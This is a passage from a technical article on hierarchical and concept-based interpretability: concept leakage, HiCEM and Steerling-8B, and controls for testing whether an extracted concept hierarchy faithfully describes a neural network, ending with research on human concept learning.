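With leakage, the final layer can put its boundary between 0.90 and 0.99 and get every species right. The total loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.06, so training favours leakage. A heavier penalty for concept errors doesn't prevent this, because the outputs could be 0.99 and 0.999 instead, and the final layer could magnify the difference.

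The unit would still pass an ordinary accuracy test, since both outputs clearly mean "brown". But even a correct intervention can make the model's prediction wrong. If an expert confirms that a wren's wings are brown and sets the unit to 1, the model will now answer "sparrow".

Koh and colleagues addressed this by training the final layer on the true concept labels instead of the unit's outputs, so that it cannot learn from the gap between 0.90 and 0.99. In our example, the model would then have to guess again until someone added another concept, such as "upright tail". Preventing leakage can therefore reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete.

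### Finding sub-concepts inside a concept

Concept embedding models, an extension of the bottleneck, give each concept much more room. Each concept has one vector for when it is present, $c^+$, and one for when it is absent, $c^-$. The model mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability $p$:

$$c = p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-$$

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik compared both designs on a handwritten-digit task in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (2026). The supplied set left out concepts for individual digits, such as "the first digit is 6". The ordinary bottleneck got 23% of answers right and the embedding model got 92%, although both predicted the supplied concepts almost perfectly. The extra accuracy must have come from information in the vectors that the labels didn't cover, which is leakage by the definition above.

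Hill and colleagues put this extra information to use. A concept labelled "contains vegetables" may have vectors that also distinguish onions from carrots. Their method, Concept Splitting, looks for such sub-concepts:

1. Train a concept embedding model with only the broad labels.
2. For each concept, collect its vectors from the images in which the model predicts that it is present. Do the same for the images in which it is absent.
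3. Train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each collection.
4. Turn each SAE feature into a new label, which applies to the images that activate the feature.

They then train a new model, called HiCEM, on the broad labels and the new ones. HiCEM computes each sub-concept's vector from its parent's and combines the results into the parent's final vector. It estimates the parent's probability as

$$p=\tfrac12\,(p^+ + 1 - p^-)$$

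where $p^+$ is the probability of the likeliest sub-concept that requires the parent, and $p^-$ is that of the likeliest one that rules the parent out. For example, if "apples" has a probability of 0.9, "pears" 0.2, and the likeliest sub-concept of "no fruit" 0.3, the probability of fruit is 0.8.

This formula assumes that the sub-concepts cover every case. If the SAE hadn't found bananas, a kitchen whose only fruit was bananas would get too low a probability of fruit. Interventions also assume that sibling sub-concepts can't occur together. When someone marks one as present, HiCEM sets the others to zero. This works for digits, since a 6 can't also be a 7, but a kitchen can contain both apples and pears.

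### Do people recognise the sub-concepts?

Hill and colleagues tested Concept Splitting on ImageNet with 20 participants. A model that links images to text named the sub-concepts automatically. Participants then judged whether each name was an example of the parent concept and whether the labelled images matched the name:

| | Yes | Same as the parent | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sub-concept an example of its parent? | 60.6% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 4.8% |
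| Does the image show the sub-concept? | 54.8% | – | 38.7% | 6.5% |

Agreement on the first question is better put at 60.6%. The paper reports 67.9% by adding the first two columns, but this counts names that mean the same as their parent, which aren't sub-concepts. The controls scored only 4.0% and 0.9%, but they used random words and random images, which are easy to reject. Related words and other images of the same parent would have made a harder control. The study shows that many sub-concepts are recognisable, though we can't tell how many of the errors came from the SAE and how many from the automatic names.

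On five other datasets, the team compared discovered sub-concepts with human concepts left out of training. They measured the match by ROC-AUC, the chance that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, but they include only sub-concepts that matched a human concept with a score above 0.7. An otherwise identical model without the discovered labels scored between 0.73 and 0.88 after the same kind of matching. The discovered labels raised the score by 0.04 to 0.15.

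HiCEM's accuracy on the main tasks was close to that of the embedding model without sub-concepts. On bird species, HiCEM scored 74%, the embedding model scored 76%, and a network with no concepts scored 80%. An embedding model that received the same discovered sub-concepts as a flat list scored 79%, so arranging them in layers lowered accuracy by five points on this task.

The layers made some interventions more useful. Correcting discovered sub-concepts usually improved predictions, and for birds and kitchens it helped HiCEM more than the flat model. A few corrections had no effect or made predictions slightly worse. These interventions are better evidence of faithfulness than the ROC-AUC scores, because they show that the model's answer depends on the sub-concept.

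### Deeper hierarchies and logic rules

HiCEM has only two levels. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik added a third by replacing the ordinary SAE with a hierarchical one, similar to that of Muchane and colleagues. They tested it on computer-generated kitchens, which they designed so that the levels could be found. The average ROC-AUC was 0.80 for ingredients, such as apples, and 0.79 for varieties, such as red apples.

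These averages again include only concepts that passed the matching threshold, but most of the varieties on the team's list passed it in every run. The new model, Deep-HiCEM, got 58% of the kitchen tasks right, compared with 60% for a flat bottleneck and 63% for a network with no concepts. Across the datasets, correcting some discovered concepts lowered accuracy, which the team says needs further investigation. The evidence for three levels comes from one artificial dataset, because the others had no labels for the lowest level.

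In both models, a sub-concept occurs only when its parent is present (or only when the parent is absent). The previous section showed that this condition doesn't guarantee a hierarchy of kinds, because related topics can also meet it. In the ImageNet study, participants said that 27% of the sub-concepts were not examples of their parents.

In 2025, Debot and colleagues proposed the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner (H-CMR), which builds in a different kind of relation. It learns logic rules that define some concepts in terms of others. For example, it might learn that a bird with webbed feet and a flat bill is a duck. A person can then see why the model predicted a concept and how that concept affected the final answer. However, a neural network chooses which rules to apply to each input, and that choice doesn't follow a readable rule.

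*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) arranges a network according to a concept lattice from formal concept analysis. In the lattice, a concept can have several parents, whereas Deep-HiCEM's tree allows only one.

Researchers have tested most of these layered designs only as classifiers, so the results show that a model can use a hierarchy to label images, but not that it can use one to generate them.

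### Adapting the bottleneck to generative models

A classifier can discard details that don't affect the label, but a generator needs them to produce a complete picture. A list of bird concepts may leave out the branch, the light or the direction the bird is facing. If the named concepts were the only route through the network, training would strongly push the network to encode the missing details under those concepts' names.

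In 2024, Aya Ismail and colleagues therefore added an unlabelled channel $u$ beside the known concepts $c$:

$$x\longrightarrow (c,u)\longrightarrow y$$

Here $y$ is the generated output. Training uses labels only for $c$ and pushes the vectors in $u$ to be perpendicular to those in $c$, so that the two channels hold different information. A user can then change a known concept, such as wing colour, and generate again. Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) later added concept bottlenecks to image generators that were already trained.

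The extra channel reduces the incentive for leakage, but it lets the model bypass the named concepts. So we need to know how much of the output depends on each channel.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, which Ismail co-founded, applied this design to Steerling, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and announced its release in February 2026 (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). Steerling generates text by diffusion, filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Guide Labs ran all the tests of Steerling described here.

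The model has 33,732 known concepts, 101,196 discovered concepts that it learned without labels, and a residual for everything else. The labels for the known concepts came mostly from other models. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. Clustering and merging reduced these to the final list, and a smaller model then labelled the whole training corpus.

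To check the names, the company asked eight people to rate how well names fitted lists of words typical of 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that other people had written averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names describe the passages well, but it doesn't test whether the units inside Steerling match the names.

The labels say which concepts occur in a passage of about 150 tokens, but not where. If the model gives a concept the probability $k_t$ at token $t$, training compares the label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

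$$1-\prod_t (1-k_t)$$

The concepts enter the computation just before the output layer. The main network produces a list of numbers $h$ for each token, and the concept module rewrites it as

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

where $\hat k$ is the sum of the active known concepts' vectors, $\hat u$ is the same for the discovered concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The output layer is linear, so each possible token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. In the final version, up to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can contribute to each token. For an answer about putting all one's savings into one stock, the leading concepts included "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Small Number Representations".

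The residual is defined as $\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$, so $\hat k$, $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$ always add up to the original $h$. This is weak evidence that the concepts matter, because random vectors with meaningless names would give an equally exact sum. The useful evidence is how small the residual is and what happens when the concepts are changed.

### How much of the output passes through the concepts?

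Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a token's score as

$$\frac{|\text{known}|+|\text{discovered}|}{|\text{known}|+|\text{discovered}|+|\text{residual}|}$$

and reports an average of 87.6%. Most of the output therefore seems to pass through the concept module. But the figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it could be high even if the named ones contributed little.

The concepts' share can also understate the residual's effect, because it ignores whether contributions cancel out. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The concepts' share is 9 of 10, or 90%, but removing the residual would halve the score from 2 to 1.

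Removing the residual is a more direct test. In the February announcement, Guide Labs reported that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. However, the technical report describes a smaller model that performed much worse when the company trained it without a residual from the beginning. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual.

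These results can both be right. Training randomly switched off parts of the residual, so the finished model had been partly trained to work without it. The model might also have used the residual while learning and needed it less later. But an earlier design had no residual at all, and Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, reported that models with and without that version of the concept module had almost the same accuracy throughout training. The difference may arise because the later design compresses the discovered concepts' vectors to save memory, which limits what they can represent.

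### What did the concepts cost in performance?

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of two older open models, Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but behind Llama 3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Guide Labs describes Steerling as within about 10% of its peers on average. That is roughly right across the six models in its comparison, but Steerling scored nearly a quarter lower than OLMo 2.

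The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation for training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the concepts. Guide Labs made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept module. It concluded that the module reduces performance slightly, and that this reduction doesn't grow with scale. But the largest of these models used about 250 times less computation than Steerling. The smallest were also unrepresentative because the concept list took up most of their parameters. The module was about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, but 4% of Steerling.

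Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that the company's measures of interpretability improve with scale. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and separated them better from the discovered ones. More training data brought the concepts' vectors closer to their names. This is encouraging, but training directly rewards detection and separation, so we would expect both to improve as models get better at their training task. The match between vectors and names is more informative because the main training objective doesn't directly reward it.

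### Are Steerling's concepts layered?

Steerling's concepts form a flat list. Some are broad and others are narrow, but each has its own vector, and the model adds all the active vectors in one step. It can activate "geometry" without activating "mathematics".

Guide Labs arranged the known concepts in a hierarchy using the Library of Congress Classification, a system for arranging library books by subject. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of its categories, up to nine levels deep, and 38% are in science. The hierarchy makes the concepts easier to browse, but it doesn't describe how Steerling works, because the concept module doesn't use it. Guide Labs lists hierarchical concept libraries as future work.

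The discovered concepts are not part of this arrangement and start without names. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens that each vector makes most likely. The named concepts include British spellings, typing errors, and words for "you" in six languages. On the company's coherence measure, most discovered concepts scored around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. A language model rated the two groups about equally clear, but it was given only the top tokens and the assigned labels.

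### Can users control the concepts?

To steer Steerling towards a concept, the user adds the concept's vector to the network's activity at several layers. Guide Labs tested this on 72 concepts. A language model scored the generated text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for its fluency:

| | Concept | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
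| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it made the text less fluent. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. The company concluded that the model had never learned to respond to added concepts, so it trained the model with steering in the next phase. This helped, but the combined score was still no better than a simple prompt's, so building a concept vector into a model doesn't guarantee good control.

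Suppressing a concept also had side effects. A concept's vector makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, and subtracting it reverses both effects. When Guide Labs subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "publisher" became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company solved this by reducing the probability of only the tokens that the concept normally makes more likely.

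### Has Steerling solved leakage?

Steerling uses a gradual version of Koh and colleagues' remedy. At the start of training, the output layer receives the true labels for the known concepts. The model's own predictions then replace them more and more often, because no labels are available when people use the model.

Guide Labs tested how far to take this replacement in smaller models. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the words promoted by each concept's vector matched the concept's name. The average was about 3.7 when the true labels were still used half the time and about 2.6 when they were phased out entirely, with no difference in language ability. For Steerling, Guide Labs used true labels half the time until the final phase of training and then phased them out. The score was 3.73 before that phase and 3.77 after it, so the benefit of using true labels earlier seems to have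 lasted.

This shows that the vectors kept their meaning, but how strongly a concept is active can also leak information. In the bird example, the vector for "wing colour" could promote all the right words while the difference between strengths of 0.90 and 0.99 still revealed the species. A direct test would be to take passages with the same label for a concept and check whether the concept's exact strength predicts something unrelated to its name, such as gender in the case of "sports".

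A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raised a related concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The active concepts do contribute to each token's score in the last step, so the warning is too strong there. But before that step, the main network could already have determined the next word through computation that the concept module has no access to, and the module would then divide the result into named parts. Guide Labs accepts that its guarantee covers specific questions about the output and doesn't make the whole network understandable.

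### Next-Concept Modeling

Next-Concept Modeling has the layers that Steerling lacks, but its concepts have no names. Kumbong, Khare and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Concept Modeling*, designed it at Stanford to generate text quickly. It works in two stages:

1. One network learns to turn a text into several levels of codes, which are entries from a learned list. The early levels have only a few codes and capture the broad structure. Later levels have more codes and add detail.
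2. Another network learns to predict each level from the levels before it. It predicts all the codes in a level at once, and a decoder turns the completed set into text.

The method generates a text in a few steps, and the early steps take little compute because they involve few codes. In the team's tests, it was 10 to 31 times faster than strong diffusion models of similar quality and needed a quarter to a fifth as many training tokens. It also solved more Sudoku puzzles than diffusion or autoregressive models, which fits the idea that settling the overall structure first helps with planning.

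This is a coarse-to-fine hierarchy, and the model uses it because every text passes through the levels in order. Training sometimes removes the later levels so that the early ones carry useful content, much as a Matryoshka SAE trains its smallest dictionary to reconstruct the input without the others.

The codes themselves are much harder to interpret. The decoder can turn an unfinished set of codes into text, so we can watch a translation develop over 11 levels. But each draft shows the combined effect of all the codes so far, so we can't tell from a draft what any single code means. Training rewards codes that help reconstruct the text, whether or not they correspond to anything a person would name. An early code might combine a topic, a sentence length and a tone.

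We could investigate a code by replacing it, regenerating the later levels and comparing the results over many texts. If changing one early code always changed the topic but not the tone, we would have reason to call it a topic code. We could also supervise the early levels with labels, as a concept bottleneck does. The model would then have layers of named concepts, but the later codes could still carry information that contradicted the names above them.

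## How can one test that a hierarchy describes the model?

A tidy hierarchy extracted from a model may not describe the model. The structure may come from the data, since words for fruit occur in similar sentences regardless of the network. It may come from the extraction tool, which might produce neat features from almost any activity, or from the person naming the nodes, who can usually find something in common among a list of examples. Each possibility needs its own control. If a hierarchy passes them all, researchers should also be able to use it to predict what happens when they change the network's activity.

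### Untrained networks

To check whether the structure comes from the data, we can run the same extraction on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: the model before training, one with new random weights of similar size, and one with new random weights but the trained word vectors. They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing each word's vector with new random numbers every time the word occurred.

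A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the team tested how well the descriptions predicted which words activated the features. In the larger models, descriptions of features from random networks did about as well as those from trained ones. With noise as input, the descriptions did little better than guessing.

A random network can have readable features because it still gives each word a consistent pattern of activity. In an untrained network, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and both features are easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but in the random ones they mostly still responded to only one or a few. The average readability score did not reflect this difference.

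Single-word features could be enough to build a convincing hierarchy. Texts about bicycles often mention wheels, so even in an untrained network the two features would often be active in the same passages, and a method that links features by co-occurrence would connect them. We should therefore credit training only with the parts of a hierarchy that are missing or much weaker in the untrained network. Allen-Zhu and Li compared their grammar probes with an untrained network for the same reason.

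Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs may learn something from trained models. They cite an earlier study in which readability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks, and another in which SAEs found much more structure in a trained chess network than in a random one. The gap between trained and random models was also larger in their own smallest models. The result of this control therefore depends on the model and the data, so researchers need to repeat it for each new hierarchy.

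### Agreement between runs

If an SAE reveals the model's own concepts, training it again from a different random starting point should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order. They paired each of the 32,768 features in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its similarity to its partner was at least 0.7 both in what activates it and in what it adds to the reconstruction.

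Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher for an older type of SAE, which penalises the total strength of the active features.

Links between features should be even less reliable. If 42% of features reappear, each independently of the others, both ends of a link will reappear about 18% of the time, and all three features in a three-level chain about 7% of the time. The true figures could be higher if reproducible features tend to be linked to each other, but we can't determine this from agreement on features alone.

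Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and a feature from one run reappeared in another about 75% of the time on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with 42%, because they used a smaller dictionary and compared only what each feature adds to the reconstruction. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

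The unstable features also covered much the same region of the activity space in every run. We can describe a position on a map by how far north and east it is, or by how far north-east and south-east it is. Both descriptions cover the whole map with no direction in common. Similarly, two SAEs may divide the same region along different directions. A node that stands for one of those directions is then not reproducible, even though the region is.

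Newer methods improve agreement. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the SAE's quick calculation of which features are active with a separate search for each input, and the resulting dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent than the average of six SAE designs. *Aligned Training* (2026) also reports that tying what activates each feature to what the feature adds improves agreement.

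However, two runs can agree because they share a bias. If the sparsity penalty favours feature absorption, a second run will probably show it too. Another control is to limit what the tool can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose features had to stay close to random directions. These SAEs scored 0.88 for readability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They also did about as well at targeted edits, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

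This is a serious problem for those scores, but "close to random" was a loose limit. A feature could have a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to the starting one. When the team fixed the directions completely, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. So learning the directions improves the score, but SAEs with fixed directions still achieve much of it.

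### Testing the names

We can test whether a name fits by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the original examples and asking them which new passages will activate the feature. The noise experiment by Heap and colleagues shows that such a test can catch names given to features that have no clear pattern.

A name can accurately predict when a feature is active even if another run would not produce that feature. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting its activity, but the most similar feature in the second SAE had a similarity of only about 0.1.

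The names of parent nodes need a stricter test, because a namer looking for a theme may find one even in a random group. Someone shown "apple", "hammer" and "Paris" could call them "nouns". We could mix real groups with random ones, hide which is which, and check whether each name fits further members of the group and nothing outside it. "Nouns" would fail because it also fits most of the other groups.

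### Swapping activity between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a simple algorithm describes what a network computes. One makes the same change in the algorithm and in the network, then checks whether the results agree.

Suppose a network has to decide whether a bicycle can be powered. The correct answer is yes if it has pedals (A) and a chain (B), or if it has a motor (C). The proposed hierarchy first combines the pedals and chain into a middle node, V, for "pedal drive", and then combines V with the motor:

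$$V = A \text{ and } B, \qquad \text{output} = V \text{ or } C$$

Correct answers don't show that the network uses V. The rule "(A or C) and (B or C)" always gives the same answers, but its middle nodes are different. To test for V, we would do the following:

1. Choose the part of the network that is supposed to hold V, such as a few neurons or a direction in one layer.
2. Choose two inputs, called the base and the source.
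3. Run the network on the source and record the activity of that part.
4. Run the network on the base, but replace the activity of that part with the recorded activity. Let the later layers continue as usual.
5. Put the source's value of V into the algorithm, keep the base's value of C, and check whether the network gives the same output.

Here are three swaps, with inputs in the order A, B, C:

| Base | Base output | Source | Source output | V in base → V from source | Predicted output |
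|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 |

The last swap is the most informative. The network outputs 1 (yes) for both inputs, but the hierarchy predicts a no for the combination, because the source has no pedal drive and the base has no motor. If the part we chose held the final answer instead of V, the output would stay at 1.

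The usual score is the proportion of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls interchange intervention accuracy. This score can be misleadingly high. Our example has 64 possible pairs of inputs, and the swap should change the output for only 12 of them. A part of the network that has nothing to do with the task would therefore score 81%, because swapping it never changes the output. We should compare the result with this baseline, or look separately at the swaps that should change the output.

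In real networks, a concept is often spread over many neurons. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the standard solution, distributed alignment search. This method rotates the activity into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

### Can a flexible mapping make any hierarchy fit?

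Training chooses the mapping to make the test succeed, so the mapping, rather than the network, could be carrying out the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that every input leaves a distinct pattern of activity in each layer, that activity in each layer can produce every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

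The proof works because a flexible mapping can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activity, compute V, and set the swapped activity so that the network gives the required answer. The mapping would then be computing V, even if the network never did.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. In their task, one person in a sentence gives something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had a middle node for the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the swap accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

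The usual reply is to restrict the mapping, for example to a rotation, which can isolate a direction but can't compute a complicated rule. In the same experiments, accuracy with rotations roughly followed the model's ability as it trained, whereas accuracy with the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. But a rotation will miss a concept that the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the mapping should be.

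Testing the mapping on new kinds of input also helps. Its accuracy was low when the test sentences contained different names from those used to train it.

Restricting the mapping only reduces the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that even linear mappings can join two unrelated directions. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers and its activity has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. Coordinate $p$ is +1 if the sum of the ones digits requires a carry and −1 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. Coordinate $q$ is normally 0, and raising or lowering it by 4 raises or lowers the tens digit by one.

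A linear mapping can describe the same activity using $p$ and $w=q-2p$. If we swap $p$ and keep $w$ fixed, $q$ has to change as well:

$$q_{\text{new}}=q_{\text{base}}+2\,(p_{\text{source}}-p_{\text{base}})$$

Going from no carry to a carry raises $q$ by 4, so the tens digit goes up by one. The network appears to use $p$ for carrying, but only because our mapping linked $p$ to $q$.

The team found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't produce such changes reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. The team then removed the two dimensions that the mapping used. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely relied on them. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts,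 and the model may represent carrying in some other way, but this is strong evidence against the carry node that the team had found with the swap test.

A convincing swap test therefore needs a restricted mapping, new inputs, an untrained network for comparison, and a check that removing the supposed concept damages the behaviour it is meant to explain. An algorithm that passes such a test may still not be useful because, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes, any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself.

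### How much does the hierarchy leave out?

A hierarchy may describe a few concepts correctly and miss most of what the model does. To measure its completeness, we can keep only the activity that the hierarchy's concepts account for and see how well the model still performs. For language models, a common measure is the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{kept}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

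$L$ is the model's average prediction error. $L_{\text{full}}$ is the error of the intact model, $L_{\text{kept}}$ is the error when only the hierarchy's concepts are kept, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the error when the activity at that point is replaced by zeros.

Suppose these errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 10. The loss recovered is then 7.6/8, or 95%. This figure is misleadingly high because replacing all the activity with zeros is such a drastic change that almost anything looks good in comparison. With the usual logarithmic error, the increase from 2.0 to 2.4 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability.

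An average also hides rare failures. If the concepts worked perfectly on 99.9% of the text and no better than zeros on the rest, the loss recovered would be 99.9%. We could then say that the hierarchy accounts for most of the model's ordinary predictions on that kind of text. But the hierarchy could still miss a rarely used concept entirely, so we couldn't use it to show that the model has no concept of deception, for example.

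High completeness doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma-2-2B. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their features closely matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

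These measures test the list of concepts but not the rules that connect them. To test the rules too, we could calculate each higher concept from the ones below it and put the result into the network in place of the original activity. In the bicycle example, we would set V using "A and B" instead of copying V from the network. If performance was good with the copied value but poor with the calculated one, the concept would be useful but the rule would be wrong.

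### Testing the links

Ordinary swap tests give little direct evidence about the hierarchy's links. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the usual score depends only on the algorithm's final output, not on its variables, mechanisms or causal graph. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under matching interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Constructive causal abstraction is stricter and assigns each variable a separate part of the network.

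Once each node has its own part, we can change one node and look at the next one as well as the output. The bicycle hierarchy predicts the following:

- Adding pedals should switch on V if there is a chain, and should do nothing to V if there isn't.
- Adding a motor should not affect V.
- If we hold V fixed, adding or removing pedals should not affect the output.

The rule "(A or C) and (B or C)" gives the same answers but predicts different activations inside the network. Under this rule, adding a motor to a bicycle with no pedals or chain would switch on both middle nodes.

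The right test depends on the kind of hierarchy. In a coarse-to-fine hierarchy, the parent comes earlier in generation, so changing the parent should later change its children. For instance, moving the bicycle at an early step should move its wheels at a later one. Kong and colleagues made roughly this kind of edit to a cat's whole face and upper face.

In a hierarchy of kinds, the parent and child features often come from the same layer. The network computes them at the same time, so neither can cause the other, and switching off "fruit" will not switch off "apple" in that layer. We therefore have to look at later effects. Suppressing "fruit" should weaken what the model predicts about all fruit, including apples and pears, but not what it predicts about hammers. Suppressing what is specific to apples should affect predictions about apples but not pears. Zhang and colleagues' steering experiment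 could not separate parent from child in this way.

Even a wrong hierarchy may pass some of these tests, so we need to know how well wrong hierarchies do by chance. One control is to shuffle the tree, keeping the same concepts and number of children for each parent but assigning the children at random. Suppose a hierarchy divides nine concepts equally into fruit, tools and cities. There are 280 ways to divide nine concepts into three groups of three, and we could use each grouping to predict which concepts will change together when we suppress a shared direction. If the original grouping predicts the changes better than the other 279, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 280.

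The shuffled trees have to be plausible alternatives. A feature that is active on a fifth of all words will seem to be the parent of many others, so each shuffle should replace it with one that is about equally common. A tree that mixes fruit with cities is also too implausible to be a useful comparison. Moving tomatoes from fruit to vegetables, and checking whether the model's behaviour fits the new tree better, would be a harder and more informative test.

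## Are human concepts themselves layered and built from rules?

A hierarchy that passes such tests describes the model, but people may organise their concepts differently. To check, we need to know how people organise them, and psychologists disagree about this.

In the classical view, the oldest account of concepts, a concept is a definition, or a list of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. A triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides. The conditions are simpler concepts with their own definitions, so the definitions form layers. Adding a condition, such as "equal sides", gives a narrower concept, so definitions also produce a hierarchy of kinds. If all human concepts were like this, we could compare them with a model's learned concepts definition by definition.

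### Are concepts with shorter definitions easier to learn?

Early experiments assumed the classical view. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Categorization*, psychologists from the 1950s onwards invented categories such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly people discovered the rule.

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, tested whether the length of a concept's definition predicts how hard the concept is to learn. The measure, Boolean complexity, is the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest formula that defines the concept using only "and", "or" and "not". For example, "large and dark, or large and light" mentions features four times, but it means "large", so its complexity is 1.

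Feldman started from six types of category that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had studied in 1961. Each has three yes-or-no features, which give eight possible objects, and four of the eight belong to the category:

| Type | An example of the category | Feldman's complexity |
|---|---|---|
| I | round | 1 |
| II | round and large, or square and small | 4 |
| III | round and dark, or large and light | 6 |
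| IV | at least two of round, large and dark | 6 |
| V | round unless small and light, or square, small and light | 6 |
| VI | exactly one or all three of round, large and dark | 10 |

People found type I easiest, then II, then III to V, which were about equally hard, and then VI. Feldman's numbers give exactly this order, but Feldman used approximate methods to shorten the formulas, and two of the numbers are too high. With those two corrected, the match is good but not exact. The description of type III in the table mentions only four features, the same as type II, although people find type III harder. Type IV needs only five: "round and large, or dark and either round or large".

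In the main experiment, 215 people learned 41 types of category, each with three or four features. The objects were "amoebas" whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number, and each category was a species. For each species, participants saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as complexity rose, and was higher when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy.

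The second factor may explain an old finding that people learn "and" more easily than "or". "Large and dark" and "large or dark" are equally long, but the first covers one of the four combinations of size and shade and the second covers three.

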